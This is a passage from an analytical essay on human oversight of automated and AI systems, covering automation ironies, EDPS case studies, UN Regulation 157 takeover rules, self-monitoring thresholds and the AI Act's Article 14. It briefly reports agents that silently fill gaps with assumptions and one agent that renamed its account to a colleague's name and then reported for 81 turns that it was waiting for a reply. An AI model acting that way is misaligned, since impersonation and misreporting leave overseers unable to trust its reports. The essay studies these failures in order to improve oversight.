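The danger is greatest in the middle, where the car drives well enough for the driver's attention to lapse but still requires it, so the conundrum doesn't imply that better automation is always more dangerous. The example is still a problem for Article 14, which relies on the overseer to catch the remaining failures even though the overseer contributes least when the system is at its best.

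In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley argues that people are poor judges of when their attention has slipped, so a driver may not know to look harder. Her analysis of 37 earlier studies found very little correlation between people's perceived awareness and their measured awareness. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, although 45% reported becoming more complacent and 15% reported mind-wandering and driving while tired. Both accounts may be partly right. Endsley suggests that Autopilot makes awareness more variable, because drivers have more time to look around at some moments and drift off at others. Article 14(4)(b), on remaining aware of the tendency to over-rely, helps little if people cannot tell when they are over-relying.

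Endsley expects artificial intelligence to make this problem worse. A system that learns from data has no readable set of rules, so its users must learn from experience where it fails, and an update may change where it fails without their knowing. This is plausible, but she mostly extrapolates from findings on older automation.

### A data protection authority's version of the case

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, made a similar case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). The document covers systems with and without AI and is not meant as legal interpretation. It focuses on oversight while a system is running, when a person can still step in before a decision takes effect. The EDPS warns that rules based on simplistic assumptions about oversight may leave providers and deployers with unclear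 duties. It lists twelve such assumptions in three groups, each with a real case.

| What the assumption is about | What people wrongly assume | One of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected; it will hand over control in unusual cases | Babylon Health's symptom checker in Britain failed to detect some serious conditions, such as heart attacks |
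| The interaction | Automation does not influence human judgement; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; overseers have the authority to decide; they have the means to override; people and machines work better together; explanations improve oversight; oversight makes up for a system's defects | Advisers in Polish job centres could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides |
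| The person | Overseers know what to do; they are able to do it; they have fitting intentions | Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff processed automated debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume |

This case is broader than Bainbridge's. The Polish advisers and the Robodebt staff worked under managers who made intervention difficult or unrewarding, and they would have had much the same trouble if the systems had failed every day. Bainbridge's argument applies most directly to two of the assumptions about the person.

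The EDPS disputes the assumption that overseers know what to do, because many organisations install a system without clear instructions on when to intervene. Staff may then be unsure whether their employer expects or even allows them to challenge an output, and they may lack the training to recognise an error. The EDPS connects this with Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks, since nobody designed the resulting job as a whole.

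The EDPS gives the example of EPV-R, a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. The Basque Country developed it for police officers and later gave it to judges. Both groups reportedly often had too little training to interpret its results and were unsure how to use the scores in their decisions. Some followed the tool's recommendations uncritically. The EDPS does not report how many of those recommendations were wrong, so the case is clearer evidence of confusion about the role than of missed failures. Employers can do a good deal to reduce such confusion. The EDPS recommends training that includes examples of the system's failures, instructions for responding to common ones, and criteria for a good decision where no objectively correct answer exists.

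The other assumption, that overseers can do the task, is harder to correct with instructions. The EDPS argues that a person may not be psychologically or cognitively able to take control when needed. Its example is the Uber test car that hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver, whose only job was to supervise the car, was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that this distraction kept her from reacting in time, and that Uber's system did too little to ensure she was supervising.

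Bainbridge meant her half-hour limit to apply even to highly motivated people. If she was right, a company that puts someone in a car that almost always drives itself should expect their attention to wander and plan for it. This accident alone cannot show that a more conscientious driver would also have failed, and one could still blame it on a careless employee.

The EDPS supports this point with Bainbridge's remark that the human monitor has "an impossible task", but omits the condition in the preceding sentence. Bainbridge calls the task impossible if the computer has been given the decisions because human judgement is inadequate, since the monitor then has no better standard for overruling it. Even a perfectly alert monitor would have that problem. The Uber driver's problem was inattention, and seeing a pedestrian ahead does not require better judgement than a computer's.

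The EDPS suggests ways to improve oversight, including having a second person review important decisions and interrupting the work with short tasks that test the overseer's awareness. It also recommends a method from X-ray screening, in which software inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable intervals and tells the screener which ones they missed. Bainbridge had warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Fictional threats avoid this problem because they test the screener without making the equipment look unreliable.

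### Which steps are logical and which are empirical

Parts of Bainbridge's argument hold regardless of what experiments find. If designers automate what they can, people have to do whatever necessary work is left. Nobody can retrace a computer's reasoning in real time if it makes decisions faster than people can follow.

A person may be able to check a machine that performs better than they do. Suppose the benefits program decides 95% of claims correctly, the officer working alone would decide 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 claims, the program would make 50 mistakes, and the officer could catch 45 of them. But the officer would also be wrong about 95 of the 950 claims that the program got right. The two would disagree on 140 claims, and the officer would be right about fewer than a third of those. An officer who overrode the program at every disagreement would double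 the number of errors, from 50 to 100.

Bainbridge's question about whose view should win is a real one, but the officer can answer it with further evidence. The payslip that lists back pay, for example, shows whether the officer or the system is mistaken.

The steps about attention, skill and current knowledge are empirical, and how much they matter depends on how quickly all three fade in a particular job. The half-hour figure applies to watching a display on which very little happens, and a driver in traffic has more to look at. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that research on partly automated cars has produced mixed results. Some studies found that partial automation led to an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

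Endsley's conundrum is also an empirical claim, and researchers disagree about how far it applies outside the laboratory. A closely related idea is the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. According to this idea, a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues report that their earlier analysis of 18 studies found this pattern, along with a loss of situation awareness. They concede that the analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

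Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The crews worked through test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and it improved their situation awareness on the study's measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

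Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not properly test the effect, because a valve in the simulated plant failed while the computer support kept working. Support may well help operators deal with a fault, but that is little evidence of how they perform when the support itself fails. They add that the awareness measure asked which readings were important but not what those readings currently were, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. The point about the valve seems decisive against Jamieson and Skraaning's broad conclusion, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence for the effect. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to real workplaces is still an open question.

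### When checking is easier than producing

Another reply to Bainbridge is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A difficult sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm in a minute or two that a finished grid repeats no digit in any row, column or box. Similarly, an overseer who could never match a machine's work might see at once that a result is wrong. Bainbridge leaves room for this when she allows that the operator can judge whether a decision is acceptable. The EDPS points out that it may take less time to confirm that a picture shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an offence.

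This reply works when the overseer has a standard independent of the machine. The person checking the sudoku has its rules, the motorway driver can see the barrier, and the benefits officer has the payslip and the regulations on back pay. The EDPS notes that people often have no natural baseline for a credit score. A bank employee can't tell by looking at an applicant that the score should have been 640, and would have to assess the applicant from scratch or wait to see whether the loan is repaid.

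The kind of error also matters, because checking for something a system has left out often means doing the work again. If a program marks a spot on an X-ray as a possible tumour, a radiologist can examine that spot, but if it marks nothing, the radiologist can confirm this only by reading the whole image, which is the work the program was supposed to save.

Even when a person can check an automated system, doing so takes effort and time. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. She also observes that people solve problems impressively without time pressure, but less well under it. The benefits officer with an afternoon to check a decision is therefore in a better position than the driver with three seconds, unless the fault is obvious, such as the car heading towards a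 barrier.

A check helps only if somebody carries it out. A driver can see at a glance whether the car is between the right lane markings, but has little reason to look after 50,000 kilometres without a fault. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied could compare the agent's code with what the task required, and they still missed most of the silent failures. Making the check compulsory may not be enough. Some plants required operators to log the readings, but Bainbridge notes that people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

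## The case that the system should recognise its own limits and ask for help

If people are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, designers can have the machine monitor itself. The system estimates when it is likely to go wrong and alerts the overseer, who can do something else in the meantime. The system then handles the first of the four steps of retaking control, noticing, while the person still has to understand the situation, decide and act.

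The EDPS describes how this could work in a welfare office. A program that decides claims could refer those that don't fit its criteria to an official, for example when the income records conflict with the income the claimant declared. In the housing case, the program would detect that a payment of three months' wages didn't match the declared monthly wage and send the file to the benefits officer instead of refusing the claim. The officer would no longer have to search hundreds of correct refusals for the wrong one.

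### Requests to intervene under UN Regulation 157

Level 3 driving depends on such requests. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the original 2021 version covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

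Suppose such a car is travelling at 130 km/h when it comes to roadworks. Under the United Nations text, the system must recognise all situations in which it has to return control to the driver, and the manufacturer must declare these types of situation in advance. The system must issue a "transition demand", a request for the driver to intervene, as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, or a failure that keeps it from meeting the regulation's requirements. For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway at an exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop by itself before the exit.

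The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. It may slow down but normally may not stop. It must shut off any film or email on the car's own displays, and within four seconds it must make the warning more urgent. The driver can respond by taking hold of the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating, or by switching the system off. The car must make sure that the driver has control of the steering at that moment, so that it isn't left with no one in control.

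If the driver does not respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, it may head for a safer place, such as the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once.

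At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about another 160 metres to stop at that braking rate. Unless it slows down first, it must therefore issue the demand at least half a kilometre before a planned event. Whether ten seconds is enough depends on how quickly a distracted driver can respond.

The car also has to monitor the driver, because a request is useless if nobody can answer it. It issues a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also find at least two separate signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. If it can't, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. In the slowest case under these limits, a driver who falls asleep could go 30 seconds without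 a warning, then sleep through 15 seconds of warnings and ten seconds of the transition demand. The car would begin to stop after 55 seconds, having travelled about two kilometres, which is tolerable only because the system is still driving competently.

The check is also limited, because blinking and head movements show only that the driver is awake. Someone watching a film can blink normally without knowing what is in the next lane.

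Regulation 157 specifies what should happen if a Level 3 driver does not respond, a question that Fernández Llorca and Gómez raised. It is harder to reconcile with their view that a Level 3 driver must pay almost permanent attention, because it plainly assumes that some drivers will be using the displays for other things. It leaves the driver's duties to traffic law. The EUR-Lex version of UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 driver assistance, explains that only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because only such a system can manage all the situations reasonably expected in its operating conditions. A Level 3 driver who disengages therefore relies on the system both to drive well and to recognise when it can't.

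### The rules adopted in 2026

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in general on 24 June 2026. One of them, UN Regulation 185, covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules apply from Level 3 upwards and rely on a "safety case", a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to the same source, the EU was expected to add the regulation to its own approval rules soon after adoption.

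The new rules keep the basic design of Regulation 157. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, they separate features that need a "fallback user" from features that don't. If a feature needs one, the system must verify that this person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

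UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the secretary of the working party that prepared them gave the date as January 2027. The later date probably refers to Regulation 185, since the forum adopted a parallel set of rules under a second treaty. Regulation 157 was up for amendment at the same session, according to the Council of the EU. The amendments affected roughly 90 regulations and, according to UN News, clarify how existing rules apply to vehicles with automated driving systems. The periods of 4, 10, 15 and 30 seconds come from the 2023 text.

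### When the system should ask

A system that asked about everything would save the overseer no work, and one that never asked would leave every error in place. The best point in between depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the system is wrong in the present case.
- *L* is the cost of an error.
- *h* is the cost of interrupting the person.
- *q* is the probability that the person gets the case wrong after taking over.

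If the system carries on, the expected cost is *pL*. If it asks, the interruption costs *h* for certain, and the person may still make an error, so the expected cost is *h* + *qL*. Asking is cheaper when *pL* > *h* + *qL*. Dividing by *L* gives the rule that the system should ask when

*p* > *h*/*L* + *q*.

Suppose an error is 100 times as bad as an interruption and the person gets 2% of the cases wrong. The threshold is 1/100 + 0.02 = 0.03, so the system should ask for help whenever its chance of being wrong is above 3%.

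| Probability that the system is wrong | Expected cost of carrying on | Expected cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 3 | Carry on |
| 0.03 | 3 | 3 | No difference |
| 0.20 | 20 | 3 | Ask |

The rule requires the true probability of error, but the system has only its own estimate. Suppose that for some kind of case the true probability is 0.20 and the system always estimates 0.01. It compares an expected cost of 1 for carrying on with an expected cost of 3 for asking, so it never asks. Over 1,000 such cases it makes about 200 errors, at a cost of 20,000. Asking every time would have cost 3,000, including the cost of the 20 or so errors that the person would make.

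A better overseer would not solve this. Even a benefits officer who never made a mistake would not see these files, because the threshold would then be 0.01, and a report of 0.01 is not above it.

A car has to check on its driver because the usefulness of a request depends on *q*. If the driver is asleep, *q* is close to 1 and a request is almost worthless. The car also has a third option, stopping. If a controlled stop counts as a loss of 5 on the same scale, it's better than carrying on at an error probability of 0.20, and better than asking any driver whose *q* is above 0.04. Regulation 157 doesn't rely on a calculation of these losses for each case. It normally requires the car to ask first and stop later, but lets it stop at once after a severe failure.

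The rule also treats *q* as fixed, although a case that is difficult for the system may be difficult for the person too. It assigns the same penalty to every interruption, even though frequent false alarms can teach people to ignore later ones.

### Whether AI systems can tell when they are likely to be wrong

An estimate of *p* can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if the reported probabilities match how often the system is wrong, so that it errs in about 20% of the cases to which it gives a 20% chance of error. It discriminates if it gives higher probabilities to cases the system will get wrong than to cases it will get right. A benefits program that is wrong about one claim in ten, and reports a 10% chance of error for every claim, is perfectly calibrated. But it does not help the officer choose which files to open, and with a threshold of 0.03 it would send the officer all of them.

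Researchers at Princeton University report that recent frontier models have become noticeably better calibrated but have not improved as much in discrimination. Discrimination matters more for handover, because good calibration only lets an organisation estimate roughly how many errors to expect, and the overseer needs to know which outputs are likely to be wrong.

The estimate can come from the length of the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, rather than from the confidence it reports. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, treated long reasoning as a sign of uncertainty and passed those questions to a human expert. This reduced the error rate of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B-A22B model on difficult mathematics problems. The result is encouraging, although a mathematics problem normally contains all the information needed to solve it.

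Agents do much worse when their instructions are incomplete. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the best agents solved up to 89% of complex tasks when they had complete information, but as few as 4% when the instructions lacked a few critical details of the kind that real instructions often omit. The agents filled the gaps with assumptions, without flagging any uncertainty, and produced work that was plausible but wrong. Low scores are unsurprising without the necessary facts, but an agent that recognised the gap could have asked for them.

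Part of the explanation may be how developers measure agents. Elfeki and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks give clear, detailed instructions and reward only correct results. An agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores as well as one that would have asked. Developers who choose between agents by these scores therefore have no reason to prefer the one that asks.

One system can need more human review than another that is almost equally accurate, which can be expensive for whoever employs the reviewers. READY, a procedure for deciding whether an agent is fit to deploy, measures how many cases humans must review before the agent and the reviewers together reach a set reliability. *Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment* describes a test on clinical audits with 16 agent systems and 750 cases. Two of the systems had accuracies of 72.8% and 72.5% when working alone. To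 reach a reliability target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%, a difference of 96 files in every 1,000. Presumably the first system's errors were harder to separate from its correct answers. A hospital that compared only the accuracy figures might well have bought the first system.

These figures also depend on how good the reviewers are. The full paper, *READY or Not: Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment* (2026), assumes a success rate for the reviewers and then varies it. Lowering that rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person, so they met the target only by not using the agent's decisions.

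This differs from the handover rule, under which a worse overseer should get fewer requests, because the two have different aims. The rule minimises total loss, and a referral to an unreliable person is often not worthwhile. READY holds the target fixed, so it needs more reviews if each one corrects fewer errors. An organisation that promises a certain level of reliability will therefore need more of its reviewers' time if they turn out to be worse than it assumed.

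### The unfamiliar case

The main objection to relying on a system to ask for help is that it is least able to judge its own reliability in situations unlike those it was built for, which is where people most need a warning. The EDPS warns that a system may carry on even when it detects high uncertainty, because it has no built-in way to stop or pass the decision to a person.

A single confidence threshold can fail when a system meets an unfamiliar language. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) studies programs that sort texts in African languages into categories and refer doubtful cases to people. The researchers set one threshold for all languages together and tested the system on tweets in two languages it had never seen. It referred most of the tweets to people, but labelled 9.3% of those in Oromo and 16.8% of those in Tigrinya on its own. Only 34% and 38% of those labels,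 respectively, were correct, which is about what guessing among the three possible labels would achieve.

A separate threshold for each language, estimated from a few hundred examples, made the system refer at least 95% of these tweets. This fix worked well, but someone first had to know that the languages were new and collect examples. If a change in how employers pay wages starts to cause errors in the benefits program, the office might not be told that it has a new kind of case.

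The EDPS illustrates the same problem with a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. The EDPS attributes this to unusual light and to obstacles that were rare in the system's training data. A system that has not detected a truck has no basis for assigning a high probability to a collision, so its estimate under the handover rule might be 0.01 when the true probability is far higher. The crash shows how a failure of perception can also remove the grounds for a warning. Because Autopilot was a Level 2 system, the crash does not show that a takeover request failed in a car whose driver was entitled to look away.

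A far more capable car could fail in the same way at roadworks. Suppose a driverless taxi reaches a motorway closed for construction and mistakes a gap between the cones for an open lane, so it drives in without asking for help. It would have stopped if it had recognised the closure as a place where it could not drive.

A system that never recognised situations it couldn't handle could still have an excellent average safety record if such situations were rare enough.

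Regulation 157 does not remove the problem. It lists road construction as an event that requires a transition demand, and its general duty to recognise "all situations" is strict. But the specific duty for an unplanned event begins only "upon detection". A car that mistakes the old lane markings for the right ones has not detected the event, so it issues no demand. The driver, who may be watching a film as the regulation allows, is therefore not prompted to look up.

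### Independent monitors and restricted conditions

Defenders of the proposal can reply that a second program could check the driving software's decisions. It could compare the car's path with a map of current roadworks, or check whether other vehicles are changing lanes. Suppose the driving software fails to recognise one closure in 100 and the second program misses one in ten. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one closure in 1,000. But if both rely on the same camera and learned from similar pictures, the second program will probably miss the same closures as the driving software, so it will add little.

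Some evidence suggests that monitors could find signs of an error before a system fails. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

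In one reported run, an agent in a simulated company was trying to get a file location from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Both the renaming and the wrong recipient were visible in the record. A separate checker that verified the recipient could have caught the second mistake almost at once.

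Wang and colleagues conclude that independent judges reading the unused evidence could have caught most of the failures, and so could checks of an agent's beliefs against its surroundings. This is a judgement about what would have helped, since nobody reran the tasks with such judges in place. A language model annotated the records and rated its confidence as high in only 38 of them. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often the judges would raise an alarm over a run that was going well.

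The other part of the reply is to restrict where the system may work. A car has difficulty estimating whether it is about to make a mistake, but it can fairly easily establish whether it is on a motorway and below a certain speed. Regulation 157 relies partly on these simpler checks. The driver can activate the system only if several conditions hold, including a suitable type of road, suitable surroundings and a successful self-check, and the system must normally issue a transition demand as soon as one of them no longer holds.

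The EU took this approach further for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle with this function and, in return, added technical requirements. The car may operate only within a restricted area and at no more than 30 km/h. If it detects misuse or damage to itself, it must go directly to a "minimal risk condition", in practice a safe stop, without first asking a person to drive.

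Low speed makes this much easier. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car stops in about nine metres from 30 km/h, compared with more than 160 metres from 130 km/h. Stopping from low speed has so little downside that, under the handover rule, the car can do it on slight suspicion. An error at low speed is also likely to do less harm.

Restrictions reduce silent failures only if they exclude the dangerous situations and the system can tell when it has left the permitted conditions. For example, a rule that limits a car to motorways still allows it to drive through motorway roadworks. In 2021, Fernández Llorca and Gómez called for a clear way to classify operating conditions, including the type of scenario, the environment and moving objects, and for new fallback strategies and ways to test them. Any such classification would have to allow for change, since a suitable motorway can become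 unsuitable overnight.

Some failures will get past the driving software, the monitor and the restrictions. Under the new UN rules, as Inside Global Tech describes them, manufacturers have to monitor their systems' performance on the road and report significant safety events to the authorities. This may reveal a pattern that no single car could detect, but only after some cars have failed, for example by driving into roadworks.

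## The case that the organisation should carry the duty

Overseers miss some failures, and systems fail to detect some of their own, so somebody has to decide whether overseer and system together are good enough to use. Several legal scholars and regulators would place this duty on the organisations that provide and deploy the system, which would have to show that oversight works before relying on it. In the benefits office, the agency would have to find out how many wrongful refusals its officers catch before the program decided any real claims. If they caught too few, the agency would have to change the arrangement or do without the program.

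### Green's proposal for institutional review

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use, and found that people are largely unable to do the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. For instance, if critics object that software for deciding benefit claims is inaccurate, the agency can reply that an officer reviews every refusal. That reply weakens the objection, and the software goes into use with its errors uncorrected. When a claimant is wrongly refused, the agency and the vendor can blame the officer.

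The agency's reply would be a good one if officers did catch the errors, so this argument depends on how well people detect them, and the evidence on that is mixed. The hotline staff in Allegheny County made up for many wrong risk scores, while the programmers who checked an agent's code missed most of its silent failures.

Relying on an overseer can also make the system worse. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its defects. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe treatments for cancer patients. The providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.

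In an invented example, an agency's program wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 claims. Thorough testing would cut that to 20, but the agency skips it because an officer reviews each refusal. The officer catches half of the errors, which leaves 25 wrongful refusals, more than the tested program would have produced without review.

Green would replace this reliance on individuals with institutional review in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and give empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposes. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and would have to approve it before the agency could adopt the algorithm. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, whereas at present it usually falls on the critics. If nobody knows how many wrongful refusals the officers would catch, that ignorance would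 count against the program.

One drawback of this proposal is delay. If officers working alone decide 10% of claims wrongly and the program would get only 5% wrong, each month of review leaves some claimants worse off. The agency could include that comparison in its justification, but a review that required evidence only about the new system would favour the old practice even where it was worse.

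Green's proposal is designed for governments. A bank that buys a credit-scoring program has no electorate to approve it, but could still be required to produce the evidence. The AI Act covers both governments and private companies that deploy these systems, and does not require such public approval.

### Blame and the moral crumple zone

An overseer may take the blame for failing at a job that nobody checked they could do. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title term for a person who is held responsible for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation.

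One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the critical water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, human error appeared in a front-page headline as the main cause of the accident. The operators had made the accident worse, but they were acting on a misleading reading, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set it off.

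Certification rules helped direct blame towards the pilots after Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Elish explains that, under its certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under this rule, if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

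UN Regulation 157 partly avoids this for cars by requiring a car to stop itself if its driver does not respond. But a driver who grabs the wheel after three seconds, without yet understanding the situation, is in much the same position as the pilots.

The Uber crash in Tempe is a harder case because the safety driver was watching television. Days after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Elish writes that this braking would probably have stopped the car in time. The driver may deserve blame for watching television and also be taking some of the blame that belongs to Uber.

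Operators do not always become crumple zones. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not know about the fault unless a patient reported pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the cause. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern in how the press and the public assign blame, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is.

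### When a duty to notice is fair

Elish's cases rest on the moral principle that a person can have a duty to notice something only if they have a fair chance of noticing it, which is more than a bare possibility. Suppose the benefits officer has to review 120 refusals in an eight-hour day, and comparing each one with the payslips takes ten minutes. The officer can properly check at most 48, so at least 72 go out unchecked. If the wrongful refusals are spread evenly, even an officer who makes no mistakes misses 60% of them. The officer could have caught any one of these, but blaming the officer for missing 60% would be unfair, because the agency set the quota.

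One objection is that people take less care when nobody holds them responsible. An officer who knows that every missed error will count as the agency's fault may not open even the 48 files. Psychology gives this some support. Laux and Ruschemeier's (2025) legal review, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, lists the user's accountability for outcomes among the factors that researchers connect with automation bias. Green partly agrees with the objection. He would not blame staff for failing at a task they could not be expected to do, but he does not want them to be "completely immune".

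The two positions are compatible if each party is responsible for what it controls. The agency is responsible for the 72 files that nobody had time to open, and the officer is responsible for opening the other 48 and reading them with reasonable care. Requiring officers to show that they opened the payslips gives them a reason to open them, whereas requiring them to explain every override does not.

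### A power to override in Polish job centres

The Polish job centres among the EDPS's cases show how an organisation can undermine a power it has formally given its staff. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories using data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support a person received, and advisers had the authority to change it.

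If the program put a client in the wrong category because it had no data on a course she had just finished, her adviser had to notice the mismatch. But advisers had excessive workloads, too little training, no clear guidelines on when and how to override, and a display that made it hard to judge whether a category suited the individual. An adviser who overcame these obstacles might then find that the local manager discouraged or had prohibited overrides. Some managers did so because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

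The managers' attitude presumably made advisers less likely to look for errors as well as to correct them. The EDPS gives no figures for wrong classifications or overrides, so the case cannot show how much of the harm came from workload and how much from pressure. But both were beyond the advisers' control, and better training in spotting errors would not have removed either. The pressure need not be explicit. In an experiment with 1,400 professionals that the EDPS cites, participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness even when those interests were only implied.

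### What Article 14 demands of the provider and the deployer

Article 14 could be read as a duty to supply the means for oversight or as a duty to make oversight effective, and the difference matters most for point (b) of paragraph 4, on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat point (b) as a notification requirement, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading, arguing that the requirement of effective oversight becomes meaningless if nobody checks whether the warning made overseers aware of the bias. In their view, providers must take measures that make the bias less likely.

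The wording of point (b) gives the narrower reading some support. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the cautious phrasing may reflect how little researchers know for certain about what causes automation bias in AI systems and how to remedy it. The courts have not had a chance to settle the question, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

It is also unclear who should bear the duty. Point (b) addresses the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But automation bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload, training and the choice of staff. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the provider and the deployer should each be responsible for the causes they control. They base the deployer's duty on Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That provision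 does not mention automation bias, and they call their reading plausible rather than certain.

This division works fairly well for the Polish job centres. The provider would be responsible for the unclear display. A manager who forbade overrides would leave the advisers without the authority that Article 26(2) requires, which is a breach on almost any reading. It is less clear whether the excessive workload is a breach, because that depends on how much time counts as necessary support.

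A breach would be difficult to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision does not show that an overseer was biased, because careful people also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier think that courts will have to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the records. If an officer approved each refusal in 20 seconds and a proper check takes ten minutes, the time stamps could show that the checks were inadequate without proof of what the officer was thinking.

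A strict duty to prevent automation bias could also lead providers to protect themselves by having their systems cast doubt on their own outputs. Overseers might then reject too many outputs, and the wrongly rejected decisions would harm the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the duty covers other biases too and changes with the evidence.

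A deployer that satisfies the AI Act may still breach data protection law. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at the whole process of granting a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, under the ruling, the process can count as an automated decision if the agency's credit score was decisive, even though a person at the bank could have decided otherwise. A bank with a trained and properly warned overseer could therefore still be making automated decisions under this ruling.

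Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, groups the requirements of Article 14 under the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports her concern about civil servants who are formally accountable for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence. She describes this as setting the human up for failure. The Polish advisers had formal authority, but their environment kept them from using much of it.

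Fink would also give people tasks that suit them. She thinks people are not very good at checking whether an algorithm's outputs are accurate, but they can give the person affected a hearing. In the housing case, the claimant knows about the back pay and could explain it in a two-minute conversation, so the officer would not have to find it on page four of an attachment. A hearing only helps claimants who come forward, and it needs to happen before the refusal takes effect.

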